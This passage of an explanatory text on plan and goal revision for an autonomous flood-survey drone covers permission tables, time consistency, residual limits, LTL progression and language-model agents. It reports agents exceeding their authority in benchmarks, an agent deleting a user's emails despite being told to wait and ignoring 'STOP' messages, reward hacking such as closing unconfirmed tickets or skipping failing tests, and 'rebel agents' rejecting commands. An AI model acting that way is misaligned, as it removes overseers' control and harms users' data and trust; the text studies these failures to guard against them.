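His evidence about commitments is weaker than it first appears. He counted any fact in the old plan that involved one of the agents, such as a forklift holding a package, as a commitment, whether or not anyone depended on it. He also used only one kind of problem, which he had designed himself, and changed the starting situation instead of interrupting a plan halfway. The results show that similarity is a poor substitute for commitments in that warehouse, but the reason is general, and the scale-marker example shows how similarity can fail with just three plans.

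### Letting the planner form new goals

Sometimes no revision of the plan is enough, because the situation calls for a different goal. *Goal-driven autonomy* is a design for agents that handle this themselves. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, describes it as a cycle that runs while the agent carries out its plan. The planner supplies a list of expectations along with the plan, giving the state it predicts after each action. The agent then goes through four steps, shown here for the drone:

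1. *Detect a discrepancy.* The planner expected 70% battery at bridge B, and the gauge reads 58%.
2. *Explain it.* A headwind would account for the loss, and so would a failing battery cell.
3. *Form a goal.* For a headwind, the goal might be to photograph fewer bridges. For a failing cell, it would be to land as soon as possible.
4. *Manage the goals.* The new goal joins any that are waiting, and the agent chooses which to pursue next.

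The same reading can require very different goals depending on its explanation. Detecting a problem depends on having the right expectations. The planner never predicted anything about the condition of bridge C, so the bridge's collapse contradicts none of its expectations. The planner would detect the problem only if it expected that the engineer would still need the picture.

Aha's group tried the design on a small underwater vehicle in Chesapeake Bay. The vehicle had to survey an area and return to its launch point. During the survey, a simulated ship passed by. In some trials the vehicle detected only engine noise, and in others it also detected sonar pings, a sign that the ship was hunting it. The vehicle was supposed to ignore the noise but retreat to a safe point if it detected pings, then finish the survey once they stopped. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in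 all six trials in the water.

The researchers had written the rule that the vehicle should retreat when it detects pings, and had given that goal a high priority. The trials therefore show that the vehicle could detect an event, interpret it, switch goals and switch back on a small onboard computer, but not that it could choose a sensible goal for an event nobody had foreseen.

A second system controlled aircraft in simulated four-against-four air combat. It won at least 58% more battles than each of several weakened versions of itself, including one with a simplified goal manager. For some kinds of discrepancy, this system first looks for another plan that achieves its current goal, and forms a new goal only if there isn't one. Other planners should do the same, because a new plan for the same goal leaves the user's instructions unchanged.

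### Should a planner change its goals alone?

The main argument for letting the planner change its own goals is that there may be nobody to ask. Aha says that goal reasoning is relevant when the operator isn't always available and when nobody can say in advance which goal suits every situation. An underwater vehicle may be out of contact for weeks. If it could not change its goals, it would have to continue a survey while a hostile ship approached. The argument is much weaker for a drone with a working radio, and applies mostly to emergencies and gaps in coverage.

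Aha also sees a need for "rebel agents", which object to a command, or even reject it, while the operator is available. The agent may know something the operator doesn't, or may detect that someone is in danger. Objecting carries little risk. If the county orders a picture of C, the planner should report that the bridge has collapsed and ask whether the order still stands. Rejecting the order is riskier, because the county might want the picture for a repair estimate that the planner doesn't know about.

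However, Aha himself calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained". He wants guarantees that an agent's changes will stay consistent with what its operator intended. Such guarantees are hard to give when nobody can predict every situation, and harder when the agent is still learning new models. The military study in the previous section also gives reason for caution, because even officers with a written statement of intent often failed to respond as their superior expected.

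If a planner can edit its own goals and tries to achieve as large a share of them as possible, it can improve its score by dropping the difficult ones. The specification should therefore penalize the planner by the full value of any goal it gives up, as the *forgo* action does in Keyder and Geffner's rewriting.

Soft goals let the drone skip a bridge without revising its goals, but they don't cover aims that nobody wrote down. Suppose the drone's camera picks up three people on a roof surrounded by water. The survey specification doesn't mention survivors, but the county would certainly want to know about them. Reporting the sighting takes seconds and doesn't change the plan. Staying overhead to guide a rescue boat would use up the rest of the flight, so someone at the county should decide whether to do that.

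### What the drone may change

A planner's authority is the set of actions that the user has permitted, as distinct from those it is able to take. A change can serve the purpose perfectly and still fall outside that authority. For the survey, the county could set it out like this:

| Permission | Changes | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|
| Freely | Reorder the bridges; change the route north of the river; skip a bridge once a listed reason has settled it | No reply needed |
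| With notice | Swap one unsettled bridge for another, using the stated values; miss an appointment with a road crew | Go ahead |
| Only with approval | Fly south of the river; land after 16:00; land anywhere except the base or an agreed emergency site; add an aim, such as staying with people on a roof | Keep to the best plan that doesn't need approval |
| Never | Plan to land with less than 20% battery; change the point values; change this table | Not open to request |

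The rows depend on who else a change affects and whether they can adjust, not on whether it revises the plan or the goal. Nobody relies on the order of the bridges. A road crew that gets a radio message can do something else. Flying south of the river changes only the route, but it needs approval because it could take the drone over the evacuee camp, and people there can't undo a low flight over their tents.

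A change often has several effects, and the strictest row that matches any of them should apply. The planner can generally reorder the bridges without giving notice, but it has to give notice if the new order misses the crew at E.

The table should also name who can approve each change. For a later landing, that may be the air controller and not the engineer.

The planner can estimate the value of asking for permission, much as it does for questions about preferences. Suppose landing at 16:15 would allow a fourth picture worth 20 points, and the planner estimates a 30% chance that the air controller will agree. The request is then worth 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, minus any points lost by waiting. The answer changes what the planner may do, even if it adds no information about what the county values. The planner should send the request while it still has a good plan that doesn't depend on the answer,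 and it should treat silence as a refusal.

Even the last row, the rule against planning to land with less than 20% charge, needs a fallback. A battery fault could take the charge below that whatever the planner does. The county should specify what the planner must do then, such as fly to the nearest agreed emergency site.

Small changes can also add up. If the drone swaps one bridge for another and later makes another swap, each notice describes a minor change, but the engineer may end up with a set of pictures she would not have accepted at the start. Each notice should therefore compare the new plan with the last one the county approved.

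## Keeping the trade-offs intact when planning restarts midway

The simplest way to revise a plan is to run the planner again on the original specification, starting from the drone's current situation. This mostly works for the bridge survey, but with other specifications the planner may drop a good plan for a worse one even though nothing has gone wrong.

### A restart that changes the answer

Suppose the drone is inspecting levees on both banks of a river. The county wants to treat the banks equally, so it scores the survey by the smaller of the two distances inspected. So far the drone has covered 3 km on the north bank and none on the south, and it has enough battery left for either of two routes, but not both.

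| Rest of the flight | Adds (north, south) | Final totals | Value of the whole survey | Value of the new part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both banks | 2, 2 | 5, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| South bank only | 0, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |

The south-bank route is better for the county, by 3 to 2. A planner that restarts without counting the first 3 km prefers the other route, by 2 to 0. It would prefer that route even if the drone were exactly on schedule and the original plan had been to cover 3 km on the north bank and then 3 km on the south.

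Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, call a problem time consistent if the decisions that were best at the start are still best when the planner solves the problem again later. The levee survey is time consistent only when the planner includes the distances already covered.

If the utility is a sum, the planner can safely start afresh, because

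u(past + future) = u(past) + u(future)

and u(past) is the same for every plan still available, as with the heron minutes already flown in the bridge survey. There, the planner only has to remember which bridges it has photographed, so that it doesn't count a picture twice.

Exponential utilities, which express a constant attitude to risk, have a similar property. Since e^(λ(past + future)) = e^(λ·past) · e^(λ·future), the past multiplies every plan's score by the same positive number. According to *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), linear and exponential utilities are the only functions of a single total that a planner can optimise without storing anything extra, at least when the number of steps is finite and there is no discounting. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that, with discounting, the planner has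 to adjust even an exponential utility at each step.

For most other utilities, the usual remedy is to add the totals so far to the state. This can make the problem much larger. If the drone can cover up to 10 km on each bank, in whole kilometres, each original state becomes 121 states, one for each possible pair of totals. Sometimes a smaller record is enough. With the smaller-of-two utility, adding the same distance to both totals raises every plan's value equally, so the planner needs only the difference between them, which has 21 possible values.

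The extra record doesn't always make the problem easy. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that try to maximise the geometric mean of their totals on several objectives. They proved that finding even an approximately optimal policy is computationally intractable, including when there are few enough states to list in a table. Their learning method lets the choice of action in a given state change over time, and in their experiments it did better than methods that don't.

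### Limits and what might have happened

A residual limit is the part of a limit that is still available. If the county allows ten minutes of low flight and the drone has used eight, two remain. If the planner restarts with the original ten-minute limit, the drone could fly low for 18 minutes in total.

Limits on an average over possible outcomes are harder to carry forward. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyse an example that Haviv published in 1996. The version below keeps his numbers but applies them to a drone that works a whole season in one place.

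The drone goes to the coast or inland with equal probability. On the coast, it earns nothing and disturbs birds on 20% of its flights, whatever the planner does. Inland, the planner can choose a direct route, which earns $20 a flight and disturbs birds 10% of the time, or a quiet route, which earns $10 and disturbs them no more than 5% of the time. The expected share of flights that disturb birds must not exceed 12.5%.

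Before the season, the planner has to choose the quiet route, because the direct one would bring the expected share to

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15

But if the drone is sent inland and the planner solves the problem again with the same limit, the direct route is allowed, since 10% is less than 12.5%. The planner switches to that route, even though being sent inland was one of the two outcomes it had planned for.

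Chong and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, the original plan is still the best one if the planner replaces the limit with a residual limit. For a limit L, this is

r = L + (L − m)(1 − p)/p

where p is the probability of reaching the current state and m is the expected level of disturbance in the other cases. Inland, r = 0.125 + (0.125 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.05, so only the quiet route qualifies. They describe the missing 0.075 as "spent", although the drone hasn't disturbed any birds yet. The coast, where it might have gone, accounts for all of it.

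Whether the planner should honour this residual limit depends on what it was for. Suppose the county has promised a wildlife agency that disturbances will average no more than 12.5% over many seasons. If half the seasons are on the coast, taking the direct route in the inland seasons raises the average to 15% and breaks the promise, even though no inland season exceeds 12.5%.

Haviv took the opposite view, that the direct route is the sensible choice inland and that the fault lies in the form of the constraint. Once the drone is inland, nothing it does can affect birds on the coast. Chong and colleagues support this view with an example in which the residual limit becomes looser. Someone wants to keep the chance of going broke below 30%, and may win a lottery before deciding whether to save or squander their money. Chow and Pavone give these figures, with a 10% chance of winning:

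| | Satisfaction | Chance of going broke |
|---|---|---|
| Win and squander | 50 | 100% |
| Win and save | 30 | 5% |
| Lose and squander | 20 | 40% |
| Lose and save | 10 | 20% |

The best plan within the limit is to squander the money after a win and save after a loss. The chance of going broke is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%. A winner is certain to go broke, and the limit allows it only because winning is so unlikely. (Chow and Pavone give saving in both cases as the best plan, with an average satisfaction of 12. By their own figures, squandering after a win is within the limit and averages 14.)

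A limit on variance can have even stranger effects. In another of Chow and Pavone's examples, the first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability and the second normally costs 10, so the total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the planner deliberately raises the second stage's cost to 20 whenever the first costs 0, so that the total is always 20. The constraint was a mistake. Restarting with the same limit after the first stage would violate the original constraint on the total, but it would prevent this waste because no uncertainty remains by then.

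Haviv applied the limit to every possible course of events instead of to the average. This stops the lottery winner from squandering the money, but it rules out every plan for the drone, because the coast always exceeds 12.5%. Chong and colleagues propose limiting only what the decision can affect. The county would apply the 12.5% limit inland and set no limit on the coast. The direct route is then the best choice both before and after the drone is sent inland, but the county must accept an expected share of 15%.

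The recorded purpose of the limit should determine which version applies. If the agency counts disturbances across all seasons, the planner needs the residual limit. If the aim is to protect each colony, the county should set a separate limit for each place. If nobody has specified which is meant, a cautious planner can apply the stricter of the original and residual limits, which is 5% inland and 30% after a lottery win.

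Chow and Pavone also give a general way to keep track of such limits. At each step, the planner chooses an action and sets an allowance for each state that might come next, so that

risk taken now + average of the next allowances ≤ current allowance

Making the allowance part of the state keeps the rest of the plan optimal as the situation unfolds. The method also works for some risk measures besides averages. It makes the planner consistent but doesn't test whether the limit was sensible. For example, the lottery winner still goes broke if the allowances are 100% after a win and 20% after a loss.

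### Aims that fade at different speeds

Discounting can also cause a plan to reverse. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of someone who can either work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work is worth 0.3, but each day of delay cuts the value of play by 50% and the value of work by only 10%. A plan's value is the sum of the discounted values of its work and play.

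| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 = 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But if the person plans from scratch tomorrow with the same values, the table is the same, so playing for one more day is again the best choice. They end up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

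Pitis proved that this problem isn't peculiar to the example. Suppose each aim has its own consistent preferences, and a rule combines them by looking only at the current state and what may follow. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The combined preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions described earlier.
- Today's ranking of tomorrow's choices is the same as tomorrow's ranking.
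- If every aim is indifferent between two plans, so is the combination.
- The rule works for any set of aims, including ones with different discounts, and every aim makes a difference.

(The theorem also requires at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.)

In the proof, the first and third conditions imply that the combined value is a weighted sum with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. Take two plans that differ only from tomorrow onwards, by amounts D₁ and D₂ on the two aims. Today the combined difference is w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the discounts. Tomorrow it will be w₁D₁ + w₂D₂. These differences can have the same sign for every pair of plans only if γ₁ = γ₂.

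The way out is to let the weights depend on what has happened. After each step, the planner multiplies the weight of each aim by that aim's discount:

wᵢ → wᵢ · γᵢ

After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working every day from now on scores 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing for another day first scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the person starts work as planned. The planner needs to store only one number for each aim. If the discounts are constant, it can get the same result by measuring every delay from the original start instead of from the latest restart.

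So to keep the original trade-off, the planner has to change the weights. The drawback, which Pitis discusses, is that the planner then follows the first day's preferences on every later day. After ten days, play has only about 1/360 of its original weight relative to work. This isn't a problem for one afternoon's survey, because the trade-off the county approved at take-off should hold until landing unless the county changes it. But a planner that runs for years shouldn't stay bound by its first users' preferences. Pitis suggests resetting the weights at regular intervals, or mixing a little of the current preferences into the weights at each step. In one version of his example, the person gradually comes to value occasional play, and 2% of each day's weights come from their current preferences. They play once, work for 50 days and then play every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences,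 this scores 3.198, compared with a maximum of 3.200.

### Updating conditions on the whole flight

Some conditions depend on the order of events, which totals don't record. The flood survey has two such conditions: the landing deadline and the preference for at most one pass over the heron colony. If the planner restarts with them unchanged, both are applied as if nothing had happened yet.

A procedure called progression prevents this. After each observation, the planner rewrites the formula so that it states only what is still required. For linear temporal logic, the main rules are:

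- A plain fact becomes true or false, depending on the current state.
- *next* φ becomes φ.
- φ *until* ψ becomes prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ *until* ψ)), where prog means the progressed version of a formula. Either ψ has been met, or φ holds now and the whole condition carries over to the next step.

Suppose the drone makes an observation every ten minutes. At 14:00 it has 12 steps left before its deadline and hasn't yet crossed the colony, so the formula is "land within 12 steps, and make at most one low pass".

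| Time | Observation | Formula for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | In the air, away from the colony | Land within 11 steps, and make at most one low pass |
| 14:10 | Low over the colony | Land within 10 steps, and don't fly low again once this pass ends |
| 14:20 | In the air, away from the colony | Land within 9 steps, and don't fly low again |

If the planner restarts at 14:30 with the last formula, its new plan must still land the aircraft by 16:00. The rest of the flight satisfies this formula if and only if the whole flight satisfies the original one.

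Progression also works for soft goals, and Bienvenu and colleagues proved that it preserves the meaning of formulas in their preference language. If a hard condition becomes false, no continuation can satisfy the specification. If the preference for a single pass becomes false, the county loses the ten points whatever the drone does next, so the penalty no longer affects the choice of route. A third pass would then be penalized only for the extra heron minutes, which the county may not have intended.

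The planner can treat the remaining formula as part of the state. *LTL2Action* (2021) does this for agents that learn by trial and error. For example, once an agent told to go to a red area and then a green one reaches the red area, its remaining task is to go to the green one. The planner can instead translate the formula into an automaton, a diagram of numbered states with arrows between them, and store the number of the current state. *PlatoLTL* (2026) points out that both methods track the same thing, because each remaining formula corresponds to a state of the automaton.

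The record should hold no more history than the specification needs, since every extra distinction enlarges the search. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, note that one bit is enough for a reward that applies only the first time a goal comes true. Their planner progresses formulas during the search, so it creates only the state-formula pairs that the search reaches. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, also build their automaton on the fly. Their method supports all of linear temporal logic, and they report that it succeeds on complex tasks where existing methods fail.

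### Passing on a target range

Sometimes the user wants the totals to fall within a range rather than be as high as possible. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to carry such a target through a plan. Its example is buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for no more than €1 each on average. The target, called an aspiration set, covers all the criteria together, so it can include trade-offs between them.

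Before starting, the planner works out which expected totals it can still achieve from each state. It then repeats these steps:

1. Given the current target, choose a probability for each action and an achievable target for each. Averaged over those probabilities, the action targets must fall within the current target.
2. Pick an action at random using the chosen probabilities.
3. Set an achievable target for each state that might come next. When the planner adds what the step itself contributes and averages over chance, the result must fall within the action's target.
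4. Take the action, see which state results, and store that state's target as the current one.

Suppose the target for a flight is 60–70 points. On the first leg, there is a 50% chance of a headwind. With a headwind, the drone scores 10 points on that leg and can score at most 40 more. In calm air, it scores 30 and can score up to 60 more. Subtracting the points already scored would leave a target of 50–60 in the headwind, which is impossible. One solution is a target of 40 in the headwind and 40–60 in calm air. The expected total is then between

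0.5 × (10 + 40) + 0.5 × (30 + 40) = 60

and, with 60 in place of the last 40, 70 points.

Every target the planner sets is achievable, so it always has a permissible action. The expected totals are guaranteed to fall within the original target, but individual flights may miss it. Here the drone scores 50 points in a headwind and 70–90 in calm air. As in Haviv's example, the target in calm air depends on a headwind that didn't occur. A county that wants every flight to score 60–70 needs a different specification.

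The method also requires a finite problem with known probabilities, in which the planner can always observe the current state and never returns to a state it has left. Adding a clock to the state meets the last condition for any task with a fixed number of steps. Calculating exactly what is achievable can be difficult, so Dima and colleagues approximate it using a few reference policies, one more than the number of criteria. They couldn't prove how long it takes to find suitable policies, but in their experiments the work seemed to grow only in proportion to the number of criteria.

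Targets can shrink along the way because the planner trims any part it can't achieve. The guarantee holds even if a target shrinks to a single point, but the planner then has less freedom later. It can use whatever freedom it has for other purposes, such as choosing actions with fewer side effects.

If a route closes unexpectedly, the guarantee no longer applies, because the planner's calculations were based on the route being open. The planner has to recalculate what it can achieve and compare that with the stored target. If no achievable outcome meets the target, somebody has to approve a new one.

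### What to store at every revision

| Record | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate totals for each criterion | 3 km inspected on the north bank, none on the south | The drone neglects the south bank |
| The original start time and weights | Delays count from 13:00 | Aims that fade quickly regain their full weight at every restart |
| Residual limits, and whether each covers one flight or an average | Two minutes of low flight left, for this flight | The drone gets a fresh allowance |
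| The remaining formula for each condition on the whole flight | Land within 9 steps; don't fly low again | The drone gets another three hours to land |
| The current target range, if there is one | 40–60 more points | The planner aims for the original 60–70 points again, on top of those it already has |

The planner should also keep the original specification and a log of what has happened. The remaining formula "don't fly low again" doesn't show whether the drone has already made its one pass or was never allowed any. If the county decides at 14:30 to allow two passes, the planner needs the log to work out that one is left.

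## Instructing language-model agents in plain language

A planner carries exact totals, weights and formulas from one revision to the next, and a program can check them. A language-model agent usually has only text to work from, so its instructions are much easier to write but also easier to misread or lose.

### Where the agent gets its aims

A language model reads a stretch of text and writes what should come next. To make an agent, developers connect the model to a program, usually called a harness, that can carry out actions such as reading a file, sending an email or moving a drone. The text that the model reads at each step is its context. It typically holds:

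- standing instructions from the developer or the user, which apply to every task
- the request itself
- a record of what the agent has done so far and what came back

The model writes an action, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the whole context again before writing the next action. It therefore replans after every result. It also infers its objectives again each time, because they are specified only in the text.

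This suits the flood survey well. If the county writes that the engineer needs pictures to choose a road, and the agent then receives a message that bridge C has collapsed, the agent can work out that a picture of C is pointless without anyone having to add `(settled C)`.

But the agent's limits also depend on how it interprets what it reads. A standing instruction to be proactive may conflict with a request to wait for approval, and the agent may mistake a road crew's message for an order from the county.

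### Ability, usefulness and authority

Suppose the agent controls both the drone and the county's radio, and could send a road crew to inspect bridge E. The crew's report would be as useful to the engineer as a picture, but the county never gave the agent authority over road crews.

If P is the set of actions the user has permitted, a planner that respects its authority solves

maximise u(π) subject to a ∈ P for every action a in plan π

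An action outside P stays out of the plan however much it would add to u(π). A penalty would not have the same effect. If the county subtracted 15 points for directing a crew without permission, the agent would still do it, because a picture of E adds 20. The agent should instead tell the engineer that a crew could look at E, ask whoever directs the crews, and carry on with the survey in the meantime.

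People rarely spell out P when they give instructions in plain language. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, uses the request "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." Moving an unwanted image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a fair reading of this request. Deleting it permanently is a more doubtful reading, although the wording covers both.

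### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a test called AuthorizationBench to measure this. They collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and wrote a three-part contract for each:

- the user's instruction
- completion criteria, any one of which counts as finishing the task
- the particular actions that the user had not authorised

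In one case, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account. The contract lets a judge record both that the agent completed the task and that it exceeded its authority.

The researchers expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. The simulated environment never blocked the unauthorised action, and the agent could always finish the task without it.

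Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for Z.ai's GLM 5.3 in its worst. The harness also affected the rate, which for GPT-5.6 Sol was 13.5% in OpenAI's own harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. Completed runs included an unauthorised action about as often as runs overall, at 19.1%. More reasoning made little difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

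The researchers built every task around a known way of overstepping, so these figures don't show that one everyday request in five goes wrong. The test could also miss violations, because it counts only the actions listed in each contract. A language model judged the runs, but a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97% of its verdicts on authority.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may well have helped, because the simulated user refused any unauthorised action agents proposed. But agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often on tasks where the boundary was easy to see. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area, but that adjustment doesn't rule out this explanation.

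In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the environment contained a malicious instruction (17.6%). This held for all four models and all three harnesses.

A target is one such pressure. In one user report collected by a later study, a company measured its support agent by how quickly it resolved customers' tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers confirmed that their problems were fixed. Another user asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and it told the test program to skip them. Both cases are reward hacking, and they also raise a question of authority, because nobody had permitted the agents to close an unconfirmed ticket or switch off a test. For the flood survey, a target of "at least three bridges by 16:00" would similarly encourage the agent to count a picture of fog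 as a bridge.

### Deciding when to ask

DelegationBench tests the choice between acting and asking in more detail. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Three computer-science students labelled every scenario for comparison.

The most useful part is a set of 48 matched pairs of scenarios. Each pair is meant to differ in one respect: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, or whether other people will see it. A model that understands authority should change its answer when the relevant fact changes.

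Pochampally shows why agreement with human labels can't establish that. He wrote a crude rule that looks for certain phrases, such as risk words, and tuned it by reading the scenarios. The rule agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models he tested did. Yet its answer changed in 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models shifted in the intended direction in 46% to 71% of them.

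The wording of the question also had a large effect. Pochampally presented each decision in five equivalent formats, such as with the options reordered. The share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model.

Then he gave the models tools and let them carry out 48 of the tasks. Every model asked for permission less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the drop, but a county shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of when it would stop and check.

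The three models Pochampally tested did much better with clear rules, scoring between 97.3% and 100% when a written policy determined the right answer. This is encouraging for anyone writing instructions, although the cases were short and mostly artificial.

An agent can also ask too much. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled delegated work. They sorted 6,623 reports into 23 kinds of failure, in seven groups. These seven kinds bear most directly on instructions and authority:

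| Failure | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departing from an approved plan or the expected course of work | 11.5% |
| Doing work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Passing a check while missing its point | 1.9% |
| Asking when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |
| Keeping to a plan that events had overtaken | 0.5% |

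People post about what annoys or alarms them, so the shares don't measure how common each failure is. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users which failures they had met, the ranking was unrelated to the one from Reddit. Those users rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.9 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for bypassing a security control. They also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. Both findings are reasons to prefer an agent that asks a little too often, at least where a mistake would matter.

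The agent should also ask questions that the user can answer in one word. In DelegationBench, the agent acted on a plain "yes" after 97.5% of simple requests for permission, but only a third of questions about timing. A drone that asks "May I fly south of the river to photograph E?" will start moving sooner than one that asks "Should I go south now, or wait for the wind to drop?"

### Rules that disappear during long runs

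In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to" (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*), but the agent started deleting them anyway. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Simon Willison described on his weblog a screenshot of her messages from 6:00 to 6:03 p.m., ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent carried on.

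Yue blamed compaction for the lost instruction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the context nears that limit, the harness replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, where the agent never needed a summary. Her explanation is plausible but not certain. She had also tried to remove every standing instruction to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. Nor does a lost instruction explain why her later messages failed. A user needs some way to halt the harness itself, without relying on the model to read a message and obey it.

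Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the case with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. In each of 100 sessions, the user asked for suggestions and told the agent to wait. No agent deleted anything before compaction, but afterwards agents deleted emails in 30 sessions, prompted only by a message such as "continue". The compaction summary kept the instruction to wait in 25 sessions. Agents deleted emails in two of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

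Repeating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because a summary can change the task as well as lose the rule. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam, although the user had asked only for suggestions.

The researchers then planted similar rules in other conversations, most of them about as long as the inbox sessions, and summarised the conversations in several ways. On average, 17% of the rules survived in the summaries. In one collection of conversations, about 90% survived when the text was a tenth as long. The summaries were roughly the same length however long the conversation was, so summaries of longer conversations had to leave out more.

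*Governance Decay* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the missing rule causes the violations. In its experiments, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 cases where the summary omitted it. One model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never did when the rule was put back into the same summary.

Newer models lose rules too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had frontier models rebuild a piece of software under three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped one rule on average, and by the tenth summary two were missing. In real sessions with programmers, summaries lost instructions on how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover the state of its work by rereading its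 files, but it can't recover a rule that existed only in the conversation. For the two models with the largest contexts, task scores barely changed with how often the harness compacted the conversation. A user who looked only at the finished software would have no reason to suspect that the rules were lost.

Prohibitions may weaken even without a summary. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares rules that forbid something with rules that require something. If a model has to end each message with a certain phrase, its recent messages contain examples that reinforce the habit. Obeying a prohibition leaves no such examples, and the rule gets further away as text accumulates. This suggests pairing each prohibition with a required action. The county could follow "don't plan to land below 20% battery" with "before each leg, state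 the charge you expect on landing". Nobody seems to have tested that wording, but it would at least give the county a figure to check.

A more reliable remedy is to store the rules separately. Wang and colleagues used a second process to extract the rules from the conversation and attach them to every summary, which preserved over 90% of them. Telling the summariser to preserve the rules worked less well, keeping fewer than 40% in the hardest setting.

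### Taking the instruction out of the conversation

An agent can break a rule that is still in its context, so some designs have another program check it. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes an agent that moves a robot arm around an obstacle. By the time the arm gets close, the warning about the obstacle may be tens of thousands of words back in the conversation. The design therefore stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation and checks the route before the arm moves. The drone's flight controller could store the river boundary and the battery reserve in the same way and check the route against them before the drone moves.

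The language model could go further and translate the whole request into a formal language. For the flood survey, it would write the goals in PDDL, and a conventional planner would do the planning. Limits could then not be lost in a summary, and the planner would apply every constraint exactly as written.

The danger lies in the translation, which can be correct in two quite different senses. It is syntactically correct if the planner can read it, and semantically correct if it admits the plans that the user meant. Suppose the county wants a picture of B before any picture of D. The model might write

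```
(sometime-before (photographed B) (photographed D))
```

This formula follows the English word order, and the planner will accept it. But in PDDL3 the second condition has to come true first, so the formula requires D before B, and the planner will find a valid plan in the wrong order. A parser detects misplaced brackets, and a failed search may reveal contradictory goals, but neither will detect this mistake. To find it, somebody has to compare the formula with the request, or look at a plan the formula allows and one it forbids.

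Formal wording also seems to do little for a model that already has clear rules. In DelegationBench, one model scored 100% with rules in either English or structured form, while the other two rose from 97.6% to 100% and from 97.3% to 98.5% with structured rules. Pochampally didn't consider this a reliable gain. The reason to translate a limit into structured form is to let a separate program enforce it. The engineer's purpose, which requires judgement about what she already knows, can stay in English.

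Editable plans put the agent's intentions where the user can see them. In Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, the agent operates ordinary desktop software and displays its plan as a list. The plan at time t has two parts,

Pₜ = (Cₜ, Uₜ)

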